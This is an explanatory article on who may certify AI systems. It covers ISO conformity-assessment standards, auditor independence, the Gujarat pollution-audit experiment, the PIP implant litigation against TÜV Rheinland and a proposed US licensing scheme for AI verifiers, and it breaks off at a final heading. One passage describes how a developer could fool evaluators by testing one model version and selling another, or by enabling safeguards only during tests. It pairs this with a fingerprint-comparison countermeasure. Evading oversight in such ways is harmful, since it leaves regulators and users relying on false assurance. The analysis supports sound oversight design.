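# Who may certify AI systems when auditors' nationality and independence are contested

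## How certification works and who checks the certifiers

Conformity assessment uses testing, inspection, audit or certification to check whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. European law requires it for many goods, including machinery, toys and medical devices, and legislators and standards bodies have begun to extend it to artificial intelligence. In an AI audit, which is one form of conformity assessment, an outside party with access to non-public information checks an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria.

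Suppose a company offers a hospital a diagnostic model and says it is safe. An outside firm examines the model and agrees. The hospital, or the health ministry that funds it, must then decide whether to trust the firm's judgment. The firm may understand software but know very little about radiology. It may earn most of its income from the company whose model it examined, or answer to a government that the ministry regards as a rival. The hospital needs an outside firm because it cannot examine the model itself.

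Other industries have faced this problem for decades. They usually have someone check the certifier, and have a government or market accept the result.

### The chain of trust

The terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards through committees of national members, often jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. ISO/IEC 17000, the field's vocabulary standard, defines most of them (ISO, 2020).

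Certification begins with a requirement, which is any stated need or expectation, for instance in a regulation or technical standard. A requirement can be detailed, or as general as "the model must be safe". Such a general requirement gives an assessor almost nothing to measure, and the later steps can be no more precise than the requirement itself.

A conformity assessment body (a laboratory, inspector or certifier) then compares the product with the requirement. If the product passes, the body may issue a statement of conformity. ISO notes that this statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

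An accreditation body oversees the assessor. Accreditation is a formal finding that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent. It covers only specific kinds of work, so accreditation for radio emissions doesn't show that a laboratory can test a language model.

Finally, a government or a buyer decides to rely on accredited assessors. An accreditation body can draw its authority from a government, contracts, the owner of a certification scheme or acceptance in the market. In the European Union it comes from the state. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which private bodies verify conformity while a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors them. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system from inside and have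 a stake in it. Where EU law requires an outside assessment, member states designate particular assessors as notified bodies. Accreditation bodies accept each other's findings across borders through international arrangements and assess one another as peers, with no authority above them except the states that appointed them.

Accredited certification already exists for AI management systems. The British Standards Institution (BSI) describes itself on its *ISO/IEC 42001* services page as the first certification body accredited by UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, to certify organisations against that international standard. A company that buys this certificate can show a customer that BSI has checked the company and that UKAS has checked BSI. However, the roles in this system are not fully separate. BSI also held the secretariat of the European committee on criteria for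 conformity assessment bodies when ISO/IEC 17000 came out in 2020, and ISO expressly allows a certifier to own the scheme under which it certifies.

CEN and CENELEC, which write Europe's common technical standards, number the layers of the system from 1 to 5 in *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024). Level 1 contains the rules for accreditation bodies, level 5 is the product or organisation being assessed, and the levels in between contain the rules for assessors. The numbering is mainly useful for tracking who must meet each requirement. For example, a requirement at level 4 binds the certifier but not the manufacturer.

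### Who does the checking, and what they do

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the product. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the product, or by investors or promoters. A second-party assessor has an interest as a user, such as a purchaser, a consumer group, or a regulator that enforces product law on the public's behalf. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

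Whether an assessment is first-party or third-party depends on who controls it. A consultant who runs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party assessment, even though the consultant belongs to a different firm. By the same reasoning, an assessment by outside testers is not third-party if the AI developer hires them and directs their work. A buyer would need to see the contract to know which kind it was.

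The four main activities also differ in what they deliver. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as the share of tumours that the hospital's diagnostic model finds in a fixed set of scans. Inspection means examining the thing itself, perhaps the system as installed in one radiology department, and judging whether it conforms. That judgement can rest on professional expertise where the requirements are general. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements that must be fixed in advance. An auditor might examine how the company handles reports of missed tumours. Certification is a third party's formal statement, after a review and a decision, that the product or organisation has met the requirements. When the company issues such a statement about itself, it is called a declaration.

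An evaluation, AI researchers' term for a test of what a model can do or tends to do, counts as testing in this vocabulary. If a test shows that the model finds 92 per cent of tumours, the hospital still cannot say whether the model complies until somebody has set a threshold.

ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An outsider could verify a developer's report that its model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but could only validate the claim that the model will be safe in next year's products. Validation is weaker, and a buyer who hears that an outsider has "verified" a model's safety could easily confuse the two.

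### What the standards ask of assessors

Four standards set the general rules for the bodies in the chain. Each covers competence and impartiality, but their requirements differ.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Competence | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Competent staff, valid methods, measurements traceable to recognised references | Identify risks to impartiality continuously; resist commercial and financial pressure |
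| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Competence criteria for each task in the certification process | No part in designing, making or distributing the certified product; no consultancy for clients |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competence criteria for each certification function and technical area | No management-system consultancy; no internal audits for certified clients; a separate person takes the decision |
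| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assessors who know the work of the bodies they examine | No offering of the services for which they accredit others |

These rules mainly cover the other work an assessor does for its client, and they still let the client pay for the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticized the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the providers they assess.

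An accredited assessor can still be part of the company whose products it tests. CEN and CENELEC list the standard procedures in EU product law, and several of them allow an "in-house accredited body", which belongs to the manufacturer, to carry out or supervise product tests. A buyer can take the accreditation as assurance that the measurements are sound, but still has to decide how far to trust a company's own laboratory.

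### What an AI management-system certificate covers

BSI issues its certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). The standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, assess how its systems could affect individuals and societies, and conduct internal audits.

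The organisation chooses much of the content itself. It sets the boundaries of the management system, which can cover only part of a larger company, and the criteria for acceptable risk. It compares its safeguards with a reference list in an annex and may leave items out if it justifies the omissions in a document called the statement of applicability. Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

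A certificate against this standard is therefore evidence about how a company runs itself. ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Two developers that accept very different levels of risk could both earn the certificate. In principle, a company could hold it while selling a model that performs badly on a safety test, provided the company had found, recorded and accepted the risk by the proper procedure. Finding out whether a model will help to design a weapon or misread a scan requires separate test results.

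ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for certifiers. It adds AI-specific conditions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. Certifiers must state on each certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not use the certificate to label a model "certified AI". The certificate has a single grade, unlike the AI Assurance Levels that some advocates of AI auditing have proposed.

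Conflict-of-interest rules bar a certifier from consulting for its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, and ISO specifies that this applies even if the work is called an inspection or an assessment. Certifiers may teach public courses if they stick to generic material, and during an audit they may point out room for improvement as long as they do not recommend a specific solution. They also need insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover, which could be difficult for a small certifier with a large AI developer as a client.

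The experience required of auditors looks less demanding. Each auditor needs education equivalent to university level, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The audit team must collectively know about machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment. The requirements do not include skill in testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) for dangerous abilities. That is reasonable for auditors of management processes, but it is another reason not to read the certificate as a finding about a model.

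The certifier has leverage over what the client lets it see. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client intends to withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without the material, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the two sides have arranged access. However, the certifier decides what is adequate, and it loses the work if it refuses.

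### Four meanings of "independent"

In 2020, ISO added definitions of impartiality and independence to its vocabulary. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. Independence is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. An assessor can have either without the other. An in-house tester may be objective, and an independent firm may be biased by its need to keep a client.

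In disputes over AI auditors, people use "independent" for at least four different things:

- Financial independence: the assessor has no income, shares or prospective job that depends on the company.
- Independence from the design: the assessor did not help to build the product or the management system that it now judges.
- Freedom to publish: the assessor can release its findings, including unwelcome ones, without the company's permission.
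- Independence from a state: no government can direct the assessor's conclusions or demand the information that it collects.

An accredited certifier of AI management systems is independent of the design of the system it audits, because ISO bars it from advising the company it certifies. But it is not financially independent, because that company pays its fee, a source of revenue that ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality.

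The standards in the chain cover design and consultancy most fully. They treat the financial conflict of interest as unavoidable and call for the assessor to manage it. They do little to protect publication and mostly favor confidentiality. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier and the client must agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other sensitive information before the work begins. A customer normally sees the certificate but not the audit report.

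The standards help least with state control. ISO defines a third-party assessor as one that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. A laboratory owned by a foreign government can meet both conditions if that government has no control over the provider and no interest in using the product. A country that still wants to exclude the laboratory, regardless of the quality of its work, has to add its own rule about who may own or control an assessor, because accreditation was not designed to address that concern.

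### How far AI auditing is from this model

Published work on AI auditing mostly lacks the links described above. The best recent evidence comes from *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026), in which Davis, Martin and Moon review what they call system integration audits. These examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another, with their surroundings and with other systems, rather than examining a model alone. Aerospace has had such audits since the 1960s. The review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and which Davis, Martin and Moon attribute largely to integration failures.

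The three researchers searched six academic databases, added 77 documents from their own collection, screened 4,259 documents in total, and kept 58. Of those, 65.5 per cent only conceptualise or propose an approach to auditing rather than apply an existing one. The 58 documents cover more than 28 approaches, which together aim to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust.

Davis and colleagues then compared the 58 documents with three conditions drawn from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process tied to a standard or certification, and evidence from whole-system tests where the risk lies in the whole system. The documents met the third condition because the selection criteria required it, but most failed the other two. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and when certification was mentioned, it was usually as a hypothetical.

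The review finds that most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor, although it gives no exact share. Only 44.8 per cent of the documents use the word "auditor", and those that do seldom describe the auditor's position or qualifications. Several roles share the work in 65.5 per cent of the documents, and the developers of the system under audit take part in 46.6 per cent. The review concludes that in such arrangements the auditor in effect becomes the auditee. In ISO/IEC 17000 terms, much of what this literature calls auditing is first-party assessment.

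These numbers come from documents, most of them academic, in one branch of AI auditing, so commercial practice could look different. The searches date from November 2024, when ISO/IEC 42001 was less than a year old and ISO/IEC 42006 did not yet exist, and the reviewers excluded ISO's own standards. The low rate of reference to standards may well have risen since. Timing is a weaker explanation for the missing outside auditor, since a researcher could have specified one in 2022 as easily as today.

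Nearly 75 per cent of the audits take an internal approach, and access seems to explain much of this. Davis and colleagues suggest that developers and managers already hold the data, the model parameters and the authority to fix what they find, whereas outsiders have to ask for access. Wilson and colleagues, who published an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics in 2021, described themselves as collaborative auditors, external to the company but working with it to obtain information. They still had to limit the audit to a single product because they could not get access to the company's other tools. In medical devices, where auditing is more developed, authorities have full access to the systems they audit under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a scheme that several national regulators share.

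## When the audited company pays the auditor

An outside auditor with full access may still have reasons to write a favorable report. In most markets the company under audit picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Economists have long worried about this conflict of interest, but their work on it has been mostly theoretical. The best evidence on how much it matters, and on what reduces it, comes from an experiment with factories in western India. Litigation provides a different kind of evidence. After a German certifier failed to notice a fraud in French breast implants, courts spent a decade working out what it should have seen.

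### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) describes how the Gujarat High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to submit environmental audits, on top of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board's existing inspections. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

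The court required auditors to be recertified every two years, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards achieved very little. Plants and auditors told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (US$200–300). Plants that disclosed what they had paid under the old system reported an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

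The researchers and the Board tried out a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had five parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's pay came from a central pool of money raised for the study.
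- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

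Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of the plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' figures differed greatly from the repeat measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of the permitted level, but the repeat measurements placed only 19 per cent there. If plants had clustered there because they cut pollution only as far as the law required, the repeat measurements would have shown the same cluster. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because inventing a reading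 just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real one.

Across all pollutants, about 29 in every 100 audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that to about 5 in 100. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

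Emissions fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution (0.30 standard deviations), and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

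The worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The Board closed plants or cut off their electricity mainly when they exceeded the limit many times over. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about US$1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about US$7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

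The researchers tested the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part alone. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat measurements caused most of the effect. People who cite Gujarat as proof that central payment makes auditors honest are claiming more than the experiment showed.

The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. Nobody randomised that change, so other events around the same time could have contributed. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately if a college team had recently rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that the risk of a recheck had its own effect.

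The study rules out two explanations for the improvement more firmly than it identifies the cause. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and those firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't simply be due to better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. It also can't be due to auditors having more money in general, since a firm could have spent the extra income on both kinds of audit.

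Duflo and colleagues' economic argument is essentially that an auditor who cares only about money will report truthfully if p × L is greater than G. Here G is what the auditor gains from a false report in fees and future business, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss that follows.

Under the old rules, G was large because plants could shop around and a lenient auditor attracted clients. p was close to zero because the Board distrusted the reports and gave them only a formal review. Random assignment and a fixed fee reduce G because the plant can no longer dismiss the auditor or tie the fee to the result. Repeat measurements raise p. A decent fee raises L because an auditor thrown out of the scheme loses profitable work.

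This also suggests why each part depends on the others. If p stays near zero, the auditor can take the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, rechecks have to counteract the incentive to win business by being lenient. And if assigned auditors earn less than an audit costs, they will cut corners no matter who assigned them.

Auditors can benefit from a good reputation too. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat, and they accept that a market with a few large auditors may provide better incentives than one with many small ones. But they doubt this is enough without oversight, citing recent American experience.

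The blogger gulzar05 (2015) wondered whether anyone needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better, and called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline. The criticism has some merit, because the size of the effect reflects a market in which audits sold for less than they cost, and a better-run market would have less false reporting to remove. But the hiring rule was ordinary. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

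The Board adopted only part of the reform. Its leadership approved it in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the changes took effect in January 2015. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the Board adopted random assignment and fixed fees. As of 2019, the Board had still not introduced on-site rechecks, the part of the package that most directly raises the chance of detecting inaccurate reports. Officials only scrutinised the reports themselves. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme, but neither adopted one.

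In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment and bar auditors who have family, business or financial ties to the project they audit. The rules leave the audit fee, and how it reaches the auditor, to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) also points out this gap. The rules also let auditors accept audits that the company itself assigns to them, and it's unclear how that fits with random assignment.

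### The PIP breast implants

In Gujarat, many auditors made up their readings. In the French implant case, the certifier visited regularly, looked at real documents and still missed the fraud.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in France. EU law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system before it could sell them with the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, as its notified body and paid it, as manufacturers normally do. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the job as verifying the manufacturer's procedures and says it did not include testing finished implants.

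The documents that PIP gave TÜV named an approved silicone gel. To save money, PIP filled implants with its own cheap gel, which it hid during TÜV's annual audits. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* counts 13 TÜV inspections between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the regulations. The implants had been rupturing at an abnormal rate when the French medicines agency uncovered the fraud in March 2010. TÜV then suspended its certificates. PIP had sold nearly a million of the defective implants worldwide since 2001, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims, most of them in Latin America.

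According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), PIP's accounts showed that it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none at all in 2004. The auditors had access to these accounts.

### What the courts decided

The main legal question became whether TÜV had a duty to look for that clue. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court to interpret the medical devices directive then in force.

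In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages. The ruling gives certifiers an incentive not to look through records voluntarily, because any warning signs they found would oblige them to act.

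French victims had a practical reason to pursue the certifier, TÜV. PIP was insolvent, and *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux* notes that its insurance was capped at €3 million, about €460 per victim. The case against TÜV lasted ten years. A lower court found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in July 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to repay damages as a result. The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the judges considered the failure to review PIP's raw-material records a fault.

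In February 2021 the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence also found TÜV liable. It reasoned that checking the records would have revealed a mismatch between gel bought and implants made. The court said this mismatch called for further investigation, and that unannounced visits would then inevitably have exposed the hidden gel. It ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Other appeal courts ruled differently. Versailles rejected the claims of more than 200 women living in Sweden, while Paris held TÜV liable only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

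On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was liable. It found that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had recorded large and recurring departures from PIP's approved quality system, played down their importance and recommended keeping the certification. It also found that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP. The judges rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006 for TÜV's liability because the suspicious purchase figures were older. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) objected to holding TÜV responsible from April 2001, because the fraud had begun only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004. It sent the unresolved claims to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland pointed out that the Lyon court's decisions could be appealed again.

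TÜV has also stressed that the criminal courts treated it as a victim. Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) confirms that this finding is final, and PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence. I do not think the criminal and civil findings conflict, because a client can deceive an auditor who is also careless.

The finding of growing closeness most resembles what writers on regulation call auditor capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the interests of those it audits. But a court can establish negligence without asking whether fees caused it, and a single case cannot show how a certifier would have behaved if someone else had paid it. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence on that question.

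### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

The EU replaced the old directive with Regulation 2017/745, which began to apply in May 2021. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but the rules are stricter. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of products. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing each applicant for designation, and bodies designated under the directive had to apply again.

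Manufacturers replied that the new designation process left too few bodies to do the work. Roughly 80 had operated under the old directives at the time of the scandal, but only about 20 were designated under the new regulation when it took effect. Long queues formed, and in 2023 EU legislators postponed the deadlines for devices with older certificates, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, partly because notified bodies lacked capacity. The delays also arose because the regulation demanded more clinical evidence and many manufacturers applied late.

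### What carries over to AI audits

The comparison between p × L and G applies to AI evaluators as much as to pollution auditors. A developer that chooses its evaluator can favour a lenient one, and a rule that changes only who pays the fee doesn't prevent this. The evaluator METR relies on donations, which remove the fee but don't make anyone more likely to catch a mistake. The Gujarat results also suggest that accurate reports change behaviour mainly where an authority punishes what they reveal.

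An AI developer could deceive an evaluator much as PIP did, by submitting one version of a model and selling another, or by switching on safeguards only for the test. An auditor could guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model serving customers, on a day the auditor chooses. As with the gel purchases, the auditor would need access to both records.

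Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. An evaluator that lost one of these companies as a client could lose much of its income, and a regulator would have too few audits to spot a suspicious cluster of results just below a limit. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, but longer assignments give auditors and clients more time to grow close.

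The shortage of experts makes it harder to threaten dishonest auditors with exclusion. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, so the Board could have replaced a dishonest one. A government with only three competent evaluators of frontier models would hesitate to disqualify any of them, and strict entry requirements could make the shortage worse, as they did for medical devices. Rechecks would require more experts from outside the first evaluator's team. Some of those experts may hope to work for a developer, and a central pool of fees can't remove that conflict of interest.

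The measurement is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Auditors and college teams in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. But two honest teams of AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because one team writes better prompts or spends longer on the task. Paying evaluators for agreement would then reward them for copying each other's methods. Rechecks could still cover narrower questions, such as whether an evaluator ran the reported tests on the right model and whether the scores match the logs. Regulators do similar work when they inspect the files of financial audit firms. These checks would catch invented results, but an evaluator that honestly ran a weak test would pass.

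## Licensed auditors in US law and the White House accord

No US federal law yet requires AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that takes effect in 2028. Three serious bills are before Congress, and the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire auditors. The schemes differ most over who may conduct the audits. Some would accept any competent firm with no financial stake in the developer, others would accept only federally licensed firms, and one bill would send government evaluators into the companies.

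### Who would need an outside check

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details a licensing system for private auditors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three sponsors from each party. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

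The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Annual compliance audit |
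| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Annual compliance audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on a powerful model but earned only $40 million would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. The regulator could not close this gap, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

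That regulator would be the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules, license the IVOs and receive their reports. This official would take the place of the accreditation body in certification's usual chain of trust.

### The annual compliance audit

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon. Once a year the developer would hire a third party to check whether it had followed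 its framework.

The third party would need "demonstrated competence" but not a licence. That competence includes experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that contracted a few specialists could probably qualify.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from holding shares in its client or earning a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.

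The bill does not define "financial interest", and it is unclear whether the phrase covers a consultancy contract. ISO's standards bar certifiers from consulting for their clients. The July text only requires auditors to describe their staff's conflicts of interest and how they manage them. It also has no rotation rule, so one firm could audit the same developer indefinitely.

Auditors would get access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. In return, developers could require them to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder to check the auditor later, because the auditor may have few working papers.

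The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers would learn whether the company had kept its own promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. The Under Secretary would, however, set minimum requirements for every framework.

### The licensed verifier

The bill requires a very large developer to retain an IVO to assess continually whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

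An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, which subcontractors it would hire and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" and that every element of the plan was adequate.

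The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
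- It has broken its other duties under the Act.

An IVO can avoid revocation over a failed model by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer did not act. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report defects. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable defect to protect themselves, as some financial auditors do.

An IVO must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This gives the developer less chance to soften the findings before the regulator sees them. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development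 or use.

The incentives that shaped auditors' reports in Gujarat would apply to IVOs too. The bill makes false findings more likely to be caught, because the Under Secretary may at any time order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But these rechecks are optional, unlike those in the Gujarat experiment.

Losing a licence would badly hurt a firm whose main business is verification. But the July text would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over losses from the catastrophic risks of a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the injured person must prove by clear and convincing evidence. People harmed by a model could recover nothing from an IVO that had merely been careless, whereas French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for carelessness in the PIP case.

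A practical argument for the immunity is that a single catastrophe could produce claims far beyond what a small verification firm could pay or insure, so few firms might apply without protection. But the immunity also makes the regulator's willingness to revoke licences much more important, and a shortage of IVOs would make revocation a less credible threat.

An IVO would still stand to gain from a false report. The developer picks its IVO, and the July text does not require random assignment, pooled fees or limits on how long an IVO can serve one client. The Under Secretary could address some of this through conflict-of-interest rules, which the bill requires but mostly does not specify.

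### Independent of the industry, but not necessarily of a state

The bill does not define independence from the AI industry. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and revenue and examine their staff and leadership for ties to the industry. These duties would presumably expose a firm in which a developer held shares. Other cases are harder to judge. An IVO whose only clients are three AI developers depends on the industry for all its income, even if it has no other connection to them. Many people with the skills to assess frontier models have worked for a developer or might like to. If the Under Secretary read the term strictly, almost nobody could qualify, and a loose reading would make the requirement nearly meaningless.

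The July text contains no test of an assessor's nationality or ownership anywhere in the bill. An IVO needs a licence and must operate "in interstate or foreign commerce", which a foreign company can do. A verification firm owned by a foreign government could therefore meet the written conditions if it had a good plan and no ties to the AI industry.

The bill's ownership rules cover only the companies under assessment. A privately held large developer must disclose everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. An IVO's funding reports might reveal foreign money, but the bill does not make that a reason to refuse a licence. The Under Secretary might be able to add an ownership test through a general power to make rules "reasonably necessary" for the licensing system, much as American regulators have done for laboratories that test radio equipment.

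The access rules for compliance auditors and IVOs differ on national security. A developer that hires a compliance auditor may impose restrictions to protect national security. Restrictions on an IVO must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the clause doesn't mention national security. The IVO would therefore face the narrower set of restrictions, even though its access is deeper and more continuous. The required findings do not include a security screening of the IVO by the Under Secretary, which would have justified the difference.

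### Whether enough verifiers would exist

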